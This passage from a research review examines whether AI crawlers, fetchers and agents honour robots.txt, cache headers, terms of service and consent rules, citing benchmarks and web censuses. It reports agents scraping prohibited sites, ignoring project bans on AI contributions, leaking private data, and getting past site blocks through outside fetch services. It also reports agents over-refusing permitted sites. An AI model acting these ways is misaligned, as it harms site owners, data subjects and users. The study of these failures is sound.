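Earlier evidence was more favourable. In a small test by Liu, Luo and colleagues, summarised by Kim and colleagues, seven AI bots visited, and all six that promised to respect robots.txt did so. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, 2025) examines how publishers write rules for AI bots. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), it also reports cases in which a bot broke the rules.

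Of the 47 bots in each of the two strict tests, 15 never requested robots.txt, so they could not have followed a new rule in it. On three other university sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. Some bots may therefore not read a new refusal until long after a site owner adds it.

### Bots that give no name, or a false one

The results apply mainly to bots that identify themselves. The log contained 19,250 different user-agent names, and Kim and colleagues could match only 405 of them to known bots. Those bots accounted for 42% of all visits. The rest came from an unknown mixture of people and of bots that used generic names or posed as ordinary browsers.

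An operator who intends to ignore robots.txt has good reason to hide, so the scores probably overstate how well bots in general behave. Headless browsers, the only category in the table that captures some of this hidden traffic, scored worst overall. Kim and colleagues also left out bots with fewer than five requests under any version of the file, so the results omit crawlers that read the ban once and left. This omission causes a smaller error in the other direction.

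A scraper that calls itself Googlebot may get access that the site owner reserved for Google. To find possible impostors, Kim and colleagues looked for bot names where at least 90% of the traffic came from one network and a small remainder came from others. They found 18. For Googlebot, 33 of 9,103 visits came from other networks. These counts don't measure how common impersonation is, because the university's filters had already removed some impostors and a genuine operator may use more than one network.

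### Following a page into an AI answer

A server log shows who fetched a page but not what they did with it. To find out, Chen and colleagues planted codes in pages and looked for them in AI services' answers. Between September and November 2026, they tested the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google offer to developers, and ten consumer apps. They divided the process into three stages: fetching a page, reading it, and possibly reusing it for later questions.

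Each test page had its own address, with a tag for the service under test, and contained random codes that no model could guess. The researchers gave a service the address and asked for one of the codes. A correct answer showed that the service had read that part of the page, and the researchers checked the log to see whether it had fetched the page for that question. To detect reuse, they then asked for a different code from the same page. If the answer was correct and no new request had arrived, the service must have kept a copy, because the first answer did not contain the second code.

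The researchers ran these tests on two of their own websites, one behind Cloudflare's network and one directly on the internet, with consistent results. Google's tool worked too erratically on these sites for a full comparison, so most of the controlled results cover the other three companies.

Anthropic's page fetcher, Claude-User, had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. It kept each copy of the file for 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule could take about an hour to reach it. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, never requested the file.

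Chen and colleagues found no such request from xAI either, but this is weaker evidence. xAI's fetcher presents itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac, and they could recognise it only by the tag in the page's address. The address of robots.txt is fixed and has no tag, so they could not have distinguished xAI's request from anyone else's.

Of the ten consumer apps, one requested robots.txt before fetching its first page and five apparently did not. Two cases were unclear, and two apps never fetched a page.

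These figures show which services read robots.txt, but not which would obey a refusal, because the test sites' file allowed every crawler to fetch every page. Chen and colleagues' statement that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt therefore goes slightly beyond what their experiment tested. A fetcher that never requests the file can respect a refusal only if it learns the rules some other way, for instance from its company's search crawler. Claude-User's requests for the file don't prove that it would obey a refusal either. To test obedience directly, researchers would need two matching pages with different codes, one allowed and one refused.

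Search Engine Journal reports traffic data showing that OpenAI's ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their rules. These data suggest that a controlled test would also find it fetching disallowed pages.

A usage condition written into a web page may not reach the model, and one placed inside a script block probably won't. None of the three services returned codes that sat inside script blocks, even when the codes were plain text in the page's source. Publishers use script blocks for JSON-LD, a format for machine-readable facts about a page, and about 40% of the popular home pages that Chen and colleagues checked contained a JSON-LD block.

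xAI also read only the first half megabyte of a page, so it would miss a notice at the foot of a very long one. OpenAI's service rejected files that the server labelled as Markdown, XML or CSV, although it had already downloaded them.

In every completed trial through their developer services, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat also reused pages across users every time, and Grok did so in two of three trials. Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for a different user.

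Web servers have long been able to set conditions on reuse through the Cache-Control header, which can limit how long anyone may reuse a copy of a page or, with the value "no-store", forbid storing it. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings of the header and related fields. OpenAI reused each page for about 30 minutes under all of them. xAI made no new request during the 80-minute test, even for pages marked "no-store".

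Anthropic also ignored the header at first, but from 17 October it fetched a new copy of "no-store" pages for each question. It still reused pages marked "private", which a cache shared between users is not supposed to store. The change may be incomplete, since most of Anthropic's answers about a public counter marked "no-store" came from a copy more than ten days old.

Cache-Control is a standardized usage condition that web caches have handled for decades, and it is far easier to interpret than "do not train". Vague wording or a missing standard therefore can't explain why the companies neglected it. Anthropic's partial change during the test period also shows how easily an operator can alter its policy in either direction.

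Reuse also limits the effect of a later refusal. If the newspaper bars a fetcher at noon, the service can still answer an afternoon question from a copy it made that morning, because it sends no request to the newspaper's server that the new rule could block. When Chen and colleagues updated a page, OpenAI's answers began to show the new version about 30 minutes later, while Anthropic's and xAI's could show the old one for a day or more.

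The experiment cannot show how often this happens with real users, since that depends on how many people ask about the same page. The two test sites were also new, and the services may treat established publishers differently.

### When a person asked for the page

ChatGPT-User behaved differently in the two studies. When Kim and colleagues barred bots from the whole site in early 2025, it kept requesting robots.txt and fetched no pages. By late 2026, it had stopped requesting the file. In the meantime, PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports, OpenAI had removed wording from its documentation that applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User as well as to its crawlers. OpenAI now writes that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a user initiates these visits.

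Perplexity takes the same position, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic makes no such exemption. It says that all three of its bots follow robots.txt, and that blocking Claude-User prevents Claude from retrieving a site's pages to answer a user's question. Anthropic has separate rules for the agent browsers it hosts, which use the name Claude-Agent.

OpenAI's position has a reasonable basis. A person who asks ChatGPT to open an article could open it in a browser instead, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. Chen and colleagues point out that the current standard doesn't discuss fetches that a user triggers. Many site owners wrote their rules long before AI assistants existed. If a page fetcher obeyed an old general ban, a reader who relies on an assistant because of poor eyesight could lose access to a page open to everyone else.

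On the other hand, a browser shows the user the page, while an AI service gives the page to software that writes an answer, so the user may never see the newspaper's advertisements or subscription offer. In a Pew Research Center study that Chen and colleagues cite, people clicked on a link in Google's AI summaries only 1% of the time. An owner who refuses Claude-User by name has made a deliberate choice about this kind of use, so the argument about outdated rules doesn't apply.

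OpenAI's argument is strongest when a user pastes in a link. It is weaker when the user asks a general question and the service picks the pages, a case OpenAI's exemption also covers. Chen and colleagues' results on reuse weaken it further, because OpenAI's stored copy of a page also serves other customers, while a browser's stored copy serves the person who opened the page. In that respect, the service is closer to a search engine's index than to a browser, and search crawlers are expected to follow robots.txt.

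Fetchers could also follow rules that name them and ignore general rules aimed at crawlers. This would preserve access to sites with old files while respecting any decision an owner had made about AI assistants.

### Refusing the request

The newspaper doesn't need to win this argument if its server can refuse the fetcher. Unlike robots.txt, network blocking has an enforcement point that the crawler's operator doesn't control. Many site owners leave the blocking to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains.

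Blocking works well against a bot that is easy to identify. OpenAI publishes the network addresses that ChatGPT-User uses, so a server can recognise and refuse that fetcher whether or not it obeys robots.txt. xAI's fetcher is much harder to block. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it made 8,286 requests from 7,774 addresses across about 1,260 networks. In a random sample of 100 requests, 62 came from internet or telephone providers rather than hosting companies. A site that blocked those providers' networks would also turn away ordinary readers.

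AI agents that operate a real browser are difficult to detect for similar reasons. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven such agents against Cloudflare's bot detection, which caught one. A detector that analysed typing, scrolling and mouse movements caught all seven. This is promising for defenders, although an agent's developer could try to imitate human movements once sites started to check them.

Blocking can also interfere with preference signals. Anthropic warns that blocking its bots' IP addresses may not work as a lasting opt-out, because the bots then cannot read robots.txt. An owner who wants to use both blocking and robots.txt needs to leave that file accessible.

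### Signed identities

Any program can copy another's name but not forge its cryptographic signature. Under a system called Web Bot Auth, a bot signs each request, and the server checks the signature with a public key that the bot's operator publishes. Cloudflare's *The Web Browser for AI Agents*, a directory entry for an agent browser made by the company Anchor, lists the address where servers can find the browser's keys.

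The software developer Simon Willison found such a signature when he examined a visit from ChatGPT's agent. One header listed chatgpt.com as the signer. Willison had at first thought the agent was hiding its identity, because its user-agent header identified the visitor as Chrome. The signature covered the website, the path and the type of request, so somebody who intercepted it could not have used it to request pages from a different site. It expired after an hour.

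A signature may identify only the company that runs the software, not the person or business giving it instructions. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* therefore distinguishes signed agents from verified bots. For example, customers direct Cloudflare's Browser Rendering service for their own purposes, so it doesn't qualify as a verified bot. Cloudflare's URL Scanner uses the same service but qualifies because its owner controls what it does and it has its own signature.

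Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, propose passing on more of this information. A request could include a header that names the operator and states how it will use the content, for example in an index with short excerpts. The header would serve as a promise from the visitor, alongside the site owner's stated preference. A server could refuse visitors whose promises were too broad, but it would have to trust the others to keep theirs.

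Signatures mainly help honest operators prove which requests are theirs and avoid blame for impostors. They don't expose a scraper that sends unsigned requests and looks like a browser. A site can't require signatures from everyone without excluding its human readers, so it still needs some other way to detect bots.

### Cloudflare's September defaults

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare announced new default settings that would take effect on 15 September. As Lee and Becker explain, the company sorts AI bots into search crawlers, agents that act for a user, and training crawlers. Page fetchers such as ChatGPT-User count as agents. For websites new to Cloudflare, the company planned to block agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements and to allow search crawlers. The block would be enforced on those pages even if the website's owner did nothing and had never heard of robots.txt.

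The July plan had a problem with crawlers that serve several purposes. Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot all collect pages for search, but Cloudflare also classed them as training crawlers. The plan would have applied the strictest relevant rule to each crawler, so a site that blocked training would also have blocked these three and risked losing its place in search results.

Cloudflare changed the plan on 21 August. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, the new "Disallow" option for training writes a preference into robots.txt. Mixed-purpose crawlers that cooperate can still fetch the pages for search. Cloudflare's reason was that the operators of these crawlers let site owners verify how they use the data. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), published on the day the change took effect, describes an "Accountable" designation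 and a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured training refusals, while Bing's support for them in robots.txt was still pending.

For some of the web's most important crawlers, the planned block thus became a preference signal again. The owner gets a simpler setting and the backing of a large intermediary, but Google, Apple and Microsoft still decide whether to train on the data. Blocking still works against a crawler that only gathers training data, because the owner loses nothing by turning it away. This is a practical reason to require companies to use separate crawlers for separate purposes, which Lee and Becker also recommend.

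### After the page has been delivered

Cloudflare can't control a copy of a page once a server has sent it, but it can control the next request, so it has tried to attach consequences to how crawlers behave afterwards. Lee and Becker describe three levels of use an owner can select: no storage or reuse, indexing with excerpts and links, and full summaries or reproduction. Owners who pay for Cloudflare's bot management will be able to block bots according to the level recorded for each bot. The same levels are only preferences in robots.txt.

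If Cloudflare discovers that a bot has abused these signals, it will withdraw the bot's verified status, and its customers' sites will then block the bot by default. This penalty is serious, since a company could lose access to a fifth of the web's domains, but it applies only after someone detects the abuse. Cloudflare can see a bot's requests but not training or the reuse of stored copies, which take place on the operator's computers.

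Payment has the same problem. If the newspaper charges for each fetch and a service answers 500 questions from one copy, the newspaper is paid only once. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that Cloudflare plans to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. That would match actual use much better, but the newspaper's log contains only the one request, so someone who can see the answers would have to count the other 499 uses.

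## Controlled tests of AI agents asked to scrape restricted sites

Unlike a crawler, an AI agent can read a site's robots.txt and terms of service and decide whether to continue. If it breaks a rule, it may have failed to find the rule, misunderstood it, or understood it and declined to follow it. Better placement can help with the first problem and clearer wording with the second, but neither helps when the agent understood the rule and chose not to follow it.

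### One page, one tool, eight prompts

*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) asked six AI agents to scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular English-language websites. It classified 1,626 of the sites as explicitly prohibiting scraping in robots.txt or their terms of service, and the other 269 as not doing so.

Each agent had one tool, which fetched a web address, and could use it up to five times per site. Agents could read robots.txt and the terms freely. An agent committed a violation if it fetched any other page of a prohibited site and complied if it fetched none. Fetching nothing from one of the 269 other sites counted as over-refusal.

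The researchers repeated the task with eight prompts. The simplest only named the site. Others mentioned that most sites have legal terms about scraping, told the agent to comply with them, linked to them, or included their full text, with or without an instruction to comply. The strictest prompt combined the links and the text with a warning that noncompliance might breach a contract or break the law. The last told the agent to ignore the rules.

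This table gives compliance on the prohibited sites for four of the prompts:

| Who decided | Plain request | Links to the rules | Links, full text and legal warning | "Ignore the rules" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near zero | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near zero | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near zero | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
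| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near zero | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Human participants | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

Grok's 11% under the plain request probably didn't come from following the rules, because the figure fell below 6% when the prompt mentioned that such rules exist. Pasting in the text with no warning added brought Claude to 83.6%, Gemini to 75.2% and GPT-5.2 to 73.9%, while Qwen stayed at 2.9%.

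The site owner writes the rules, but most of the difference in the agents' behavior came from the prompt, which the user or the agent's developer writes. Imperial and colleagues point out that ordinary users are unlikely to paste in pages of legal text. They suggest it might be appropriate to require model providers to build similar instructions into their systems.

### Refusing the right sites

An agent that refused every request would score 100% on the prohibited sites. To see whether an agent responds to a site's actual rules, one has to compare its refusals on the two groups of sites:

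| Who decided, and under which prompt | Refused, prohibited sites | Refused, other sites | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude, rules pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| Gemini, told to comply | 26.8% | 12.6% | 14.2 |
| Gemini, rules pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Humans, plain request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
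| Humans, links and legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

When given the text, Claude and Gemini distinguished well between the two groups. Claude's near-perfect score under "ignore the rules" is much less impressive because it refused almost everything. Imperial and colleagues suspect that the instruction itself triggered Claude's safety training. These refusals still give site owners useful protection against users who announce bad intentions, but a user can avoid them by leaving out the instruction.

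The human figures come from 180 people in the United States, in six groups of 30. Each saw 15 sites and chose between a "scrape" button and a "do not scrape" button. They were more cautious than the agents under the plain request, but poor at telling which sites prohibited scraping. That is understandable for the groups given the plain request, whose screens had no links to the rules. Participants with links but no legal warning opened the terms for 38.9% of the prohibited sites, compared with 57.8% for those who also saw the warning. Participants complied 67.1% of the time when they had read the terms and 55.7% when they hadn't, although more careful people may simply have been more likely to read them.

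Pressing a button in a study also differs from fetching pages as an agent's job, because the participants had no use for the page and lost nothing by refusing.

### What counts as prohibited

The near-zero rates depend on a broad definition of "prohibited". For 1,024 of the 1,626 sites (63%), the label is based only on the terms of service. Imperial and colleagues included terms that forbid copying or reproducing content, even if the terms don't mention automated access, because scraping involves copying. They also included terms that forbid AI training. If the newspaper with the flood picture wrote "no AI training" in its terms, it would count as prohibiting all scraping, even though it wants search engines to visit. The benchmark therefore merges rules about access with rules about use, which the AIPREF vocabulary was designed to separate.

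The robots.txt labels have a different problem. A file counted as prohibiting scraping if it barred an AI crawler by name, such as ClaudeBot. The test agents' tool used the name AcademicResearchBot when contacting servers, so rules for ClaudeBot did not apply to it. An agent could read such a file correctly and conclude that it was free to continue. This affects at most the 101 sites whose label depends on robots.txt alone.

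The researchers checked 15% of the labels by hand and agreed with about 98% of them. This shows the software applied the criteria accurately, but the criteria remain debatable.

Fetching one landing page is a minor act that a browser performs for every visitor, and none of the prompts explained why the user wanted the page. An agent that fetched a landing page in these tests might still refuse to copy a newspaper's archive for a training set. Imperial and colleagues do not claim that any particular violation was illegal. Courts have begun to consider that question in lawsuits over scraping.

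These objections matter less for comparisons between prompts, because the sites and labels stayed the same. Claude must have been able to recognise most of the prohibitions, since it complied with them once it had the text. But pasting in the text may have worked partly as a hint, because a user who includes pages of legal terms presumably wants the agent to take them into account.

The exact rates are likely to be out of date because all six models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Each agent also tried each site only once per prompt. GPT-5.2, one of the six, judged whether each run was a violation, but it had the list of fetched addresses, which leaves little room for bias in its own favour.

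### Failing to find the condition

When the prompt linked to the rules, GPT-5.2 fetched robots.txt every time and a terms page for 82.8% of the prohibited sites, but it complied in only 14.2% of cases. Imperial and colleagues conclude that looking up the rules does not produce compliance. However, an agent that followed the links often received less of the text than one that had it in the prompt. The tool cut each page off after 8,000 characters, while the pasted terms could run to 100,000, so an agent using the links would have missed any ban that appeared after the cutoff.

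Some links also led to the wrong page. The link for Microsoft's terms opened a page about recycling. Claude noted that it could not check the real terms and scraped the site anyway, which was a violation. When the terms for the car rental company Budget did not load properly, the same model, given the same prompt, refused because it could not check them, which counted as over-refusal.

Without links, agents may not look for rules at all. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested this in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, using 106 programming tasks from 49 open-source projects. Some of these projects ban AI-written contributions, while others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain tests or leave some steps to a human. The rules are usually in a file that human contributors know to check. Four coding agents opened the relevant file in 12 of 347 unaided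 runs (3.5%), excluding cases where their software loaded it automatically. In 242 of 248 violations, the agent never opened the file.

When Yang and colleagues copied the disclosure rule into a file that the agents always load, the share of runs with a truthful disclosure rose from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not improve.

Another drawback of putting a condition inside a file is that an agent may have to open the file to see it. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents ordinary office tasks and measured how often they opened personal data that the task didn't require. The rates ranged from 7% to 52%. In 44 of the 1,182 cases, the sensitive text itself carried a marker such as "CONFIDENTIAL", followed by a ban on sharing it.

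These markers did not reliably prevent leaks. When the researchers asked about the data afterwards, five agents disclosed it at least 3 percentage points more often in the marked cases than in the others, and three disclosed it less often. GPT-5.1 opened unnecessary data at the same rate in both groups, about 20%, but disclosed it in 18% of marked cases compared with 26% of the rest. This could be because the agent noticed the marker only after opening the file. However, the marked and unmarked cases involved different tasks, and a single case changes a rate by over 2 points, so the comparison can't show that the markers caused any of these differences.

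### Failing to understand it

Imperial and colleagues also examined the reasons agents gave for scraping prohibited sites. They sampled 1,260 violations, 30 for each agent under each prompt except "ignore the rules", and used another model to sort the explanations. Agents gave a reason in 535 of them. In 69.7% of these, the agent disregarded the terms of service after finding that robots.txt permitted scraping. In another 18.5%, the agent misread the terms as permitting scraping. Agents dismissed the terms as not legally binding in only 0.9%.

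The researchers attribute most violations to poor legal interpretation. This is plausible, but the largest category combines different failures. It includes agents that never opened the terms and so did not find the rule, as well as agents that had the terms in their prompt but relied on robots.txt. These agents either misunderstood which document mattered or chose the more convenient one. In many cases they may have read robots.txt correctly, since 63% of the prohibited sites had no relevant ban there. More than half of the sampled violations came with no explanation, and a model's stated reason need not be the real cause of its behavior.

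Permission can also be limited in scope. In *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an agent works for a car insurer and has tools for analysing dashcam footage. In one request, the agent is asked whether a claimant was in the car and told that she has consented to the processing of facial data. The agent may switch on face detection, but the scoring rules forbid it to detect number plates. In another request, customers have agreed to the sale of their data, but the agent must still leave out their location history.

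Seven models produced lawful tool calls in 38% to 55% of trials across the benchmark's six areas of law. Adding the relevant legal text to the instructions made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that Lichkovski and colleagues tested this way. These results probably make the agents look worse than they are. The standing instructions told the agents to be as comprehensive as possible and not to ask for permission, which encourages the excess that the test penalises. The researchers also discarded any trial in which the agent did not call the required tool, so an agent that refused the whole request got no credit. They acknowledge that data protection law sometimes allows processing without consent, which their scoring does not account for.

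If nobody has written a condition down, the agent has to infer it. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents access to a user's messages, calendar and notes and asked for things like a status update for a manager. On average, the agents included something inappropriate in 67.9% of 117 scenarios. The researchers had selected scenarios in which other models leaked information, so this average is not an estimate for everyday use. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. Both included the required information in most scenarios, so some models can evidently infer an unwritten condition and still do the task.

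### Declining to follow it

The clearest evidence of agents not following a rule comes from projects that ban AI contributions. When Yang and colleagues quoted the ban word for word in a file the agents always load, three of the four agents never refused the task, and the fourth, GPT-5.5, refused in 3 of 30 runs. Afterward, the researchers told the agents they had violated the ban and asked them to withdraw the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

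An agent can obey a disclosure rule and still finish its task, but obeying a ban means giving up the task. The agents apparently put the user's request for a fix ahead of the project's rule. In the experiment, however, they only prepared a contribution on a test machine, and a person could still have decided not to submit it, so some project maintainers might not consider it a violation.

The same pattern appears with other material. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) reports that 11 of 12 models that handle both images and text failed to respect copyrighted content even when it carried a copyright notice. Such models may refuse a direct request for a protected text but process an excerpt that the user supplies. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Agents generally recognised sensitive data and acted safely, but some gave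 way when users pressed them, for example for supplier information they were not authorised to disclose.

Agents can also get past a site's technical defences. Imperial and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 fetched 409 sites through outside services that retrieve pages on request, including some sites that had first blocked it. The agent may have treated the block as a technical fault. Either way, a site owner who wants to keep the agent out has to recognise and block requests from these services too.

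*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested an agent running on a DeepSeek model in a simulated Hong Kong investment firm. The agent had to email quarterly updates to clients. The contact database had 415 records, each with a field for marketing consent, and only 14 people were eligible. A manager then applied pressure gradually, sending up to six messages asking for more recipients. None of the messages gave permission to ignore the rules.

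The firm's standing instructions greatly affected how often the agent emailed ineligible people. When the instructions stated who was eligible, it did so in 4 of 15 runs with all six messages. (The abstract's figure of 2 of 15 is for a version with three messages.) When they mentioned only "client communications and quarterly reporting", it did so in 13 of 15. The largest of these mailings reached 220 people, 131 of whom had no demonstrable consent. The consent fields were the same in both versions, so they offered little protection unless the firm also told the agent that they mattered.

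When its instructions included the rules, the agent often explained correctly that a blank consent field is not consent. It still widened its search beyond the eligible group in all 15 runs, though it usually didn't email anyone ineligible. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever restriction it can ignore to gain the most contacts and gives no weight to the law, but the data don't quite support this. In one version of the database, ignoring consent would have expanded the pool to 140 people and ignoring investor status to 94, yet the agent kept the consent requirement. It dropped that requirement only in a version where ignoring investor status would have added almost no one.

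The study's only author sells advice on AI governance and scored the runs himself. Nearly all the runs used one model. The most robust result is the one that depends least on his judgement or the model's. When he left the instructions vague but added a check outside the model before each email, the agent tried to contact ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt. In two of those runs, the agent emailed nobody, not even the clients who had agreed to be emailed.

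## Counts of websites, traffic and datasets

In an experiment, the researcher supplies the usage condition, but on the open web an owner has to write it, visitors have to respect it, and it has to stay attached when a developer assembles a dataset. Counts of real websites, traffic and datasets give some idea of how often each happens, though they rarely show why.

### How many sites refuse

AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026) reports a census of the 10,000 most popular web domains on 25 November 2026. AnswerIndex could read robots.txt on 6,368 of them. Of these files, 16.8% barred OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and 17.8% barred CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers train on. Only 6.7% barred OpenAI's search crawler.

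AnswerIndex originally counted 1,785 of 7,083 sites (25.2%) as barring GPTBot. About 1,070 of them barred it in their robots.txt files. On the other 715, the server returned error 401 or 403 instead of robots.txt, and AnswerIndex treated each error as a ban on every crawler. But under RFC 9309, a crawler that gets one of these errors may behave as if the site had no robots.txt, so four days later AnswerIndex removed the 715 sites from the calculation. The figure for OpenAI's search crawler fell even more than GPTBot's, from 16.2% to 6.7%.

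The correction is right for a count of preference signals, but a server that refuses an unfamiliar program's request for robots.txt may well refuse AI crawlers too. The 715 sites could therefore include some of the most closed in the census.

A count of robots.txt files can miss most of the sites that actively block AI crawlers. In an earlier study, *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) visited the 10,000 most popular sites of October 2024 as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Of the 1,433 sites that let the browser in but blocked the crawlers, only 35 also named the two crawlers in robots.txt.

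Other censuses give different figures for GPTBot, mainly because they cover different sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited websites. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by the web scraping company Zyte, covers 11,100 popular landing pages. The IPTC checks about 500 news publishers.

| Census | Sites | Share barring GPTBot |
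|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Top million | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Top thousand | 25.2% |
| AnswerIndex, 2026 | Top 10,000, readable files only | 16.8% |
| Zyte, 2026 | 11,100 landing pages, bans by name only | 8.4% |
| IPTC, 2026 | News publishers | 38.1% |

Zyte reports that a further 27.2% of sites bar every crawler through a general rule, and concludes that nearly four in ten popular sites are closed to an AI crawler that obeys such rules. The 27.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the other counts. A general ban would normally bar OpenAI's search crawler, but AnswerIndex found that only 6.7% of files barred it. Liu and colleagues found general bans on fewer than 2% of the popular sites they studied. Zyte may have included general rules that close only part of a site, although it describes them as blanket bans.

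Few publishers have adopted the newer signals. Of the publishers that the IPTC checks, 194 barred GPTBot, but only nine had a TDMRep file and two had an RSL licence. Their lists of crawler names also have gaps, as 14% of those that barred GPTBot had not barred Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Half of all the publishers checked barred no AI crawler, while a quarter barred more than 20.

### From a surge to a bargaining position

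Almost none of these rules existed before August 2023, when OpenAI announced GPTBot. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reported that the number of sites with a rule for GPTBot rose from zero to almost 125,000 that month and reached 578,000 by November. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 websites, focusing on the sources of large text datasets such as C4 and RefinedWeb. It found that restrictions were increasing in both robots.txt and terms of service, and that the two sometimes contradicted each other.

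The growth then slowed, and Liu and colleagues found that 484 of the 40,455 popular sites they followed had removed their restrictions on GPTBot by October 2024. Many of the 484 belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of other AI companies.

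For these publishers, a refusal is partly a bargaining position. It can earn them money without technical enforcement, as long as the AI company would respect it or fears a lawsuit for ignoring it. Individual creators have much less to bargain with.

### Artists who would like to refuse

A site without a refusal may belong to somebody who wanted to refuse but didn't know how. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, two-thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. Over 97% said they would want to use a mechanism that blocked AI crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Among the artists who were new to robots.txt, 75% said after reading a short explanation that they would probably use it, though 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it.

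Thirty-eight of the artists knew about robots.txt and had a personal website, but 27 of them had never used robots.txt on their site, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file.

Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 artists' websites and opened accounts with the eight most common hosting services to see what those services allow. Only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt freely, and none of the artists in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a switch that disallowed ten AI crawlers in the file, and 49 of the 293 artists who used Squarespace (17%) had turned it on. ArtStation gave artists no control over the file and did not bar AI crawlers in it, though it challenged automated visitors with captcha-like tests. Carbonmade barred GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers.

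The gap between the 75% who said they would use robots.txt and the 17% who had flipped the switch is probably exaggerated. The two figures come from different groups, and the survey may have attracted unusually worried artists, because the researchers recruited through artists' networks and asked participants to pass the survey on. Of the 169 participants who had already taken steps against AI, 71% used Glaze, a program that alters pictures to make them harder for AI models to imitate. Shawn Shan, a co-author of the study, helped create Glaze.

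Even so, the results are evidence against treating the lack of a stated refusal as consent, which the IETF's draft vocabulary leaves developers free to do. For many of these artists, whether a refusal is stated depends on the hosting company's default setting.

### Reputable news sites refuse more often

Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sources. Among the sites with a valid robots.txt, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones barred at least one AI crawler or fetcher from the whole site. In archived copies, the reputable sites' rate rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the misinformation sites'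 rate stayed below 10%.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern for GPTBot alone. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. By political leaning, the rates were 58.0% for neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. Both studies rely on the same organisation's ratings, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

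Popularity could explain part of the difference, since popular sites refuse more often and may have more staff to manage refusals. But the top thousand sites refuse GPTBot only about twice as often as the top 100,000, whereas reputable sites refuse more than six times as often as misinformation sites.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is smaller when servers themselves block crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites blocked requests made under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Fewer than 2% of the misinformation sites that blocked these requests had a matching rule in robots.txt. Some of these sites may be using general bot protection that has little to do with AI training.

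If developers honour these refusals, a smaller share of their training data will come from careful news organisations. Suppose a developer starts with equal amounts of text from outlets with high and low factual ratings, then removes the outlets that bar GPTBot. If the outlets are all the same size, 44.6% of the high-rated text and 96.3% of the low-rated text remain, so the high-rated share drops from 50% to about 32%.

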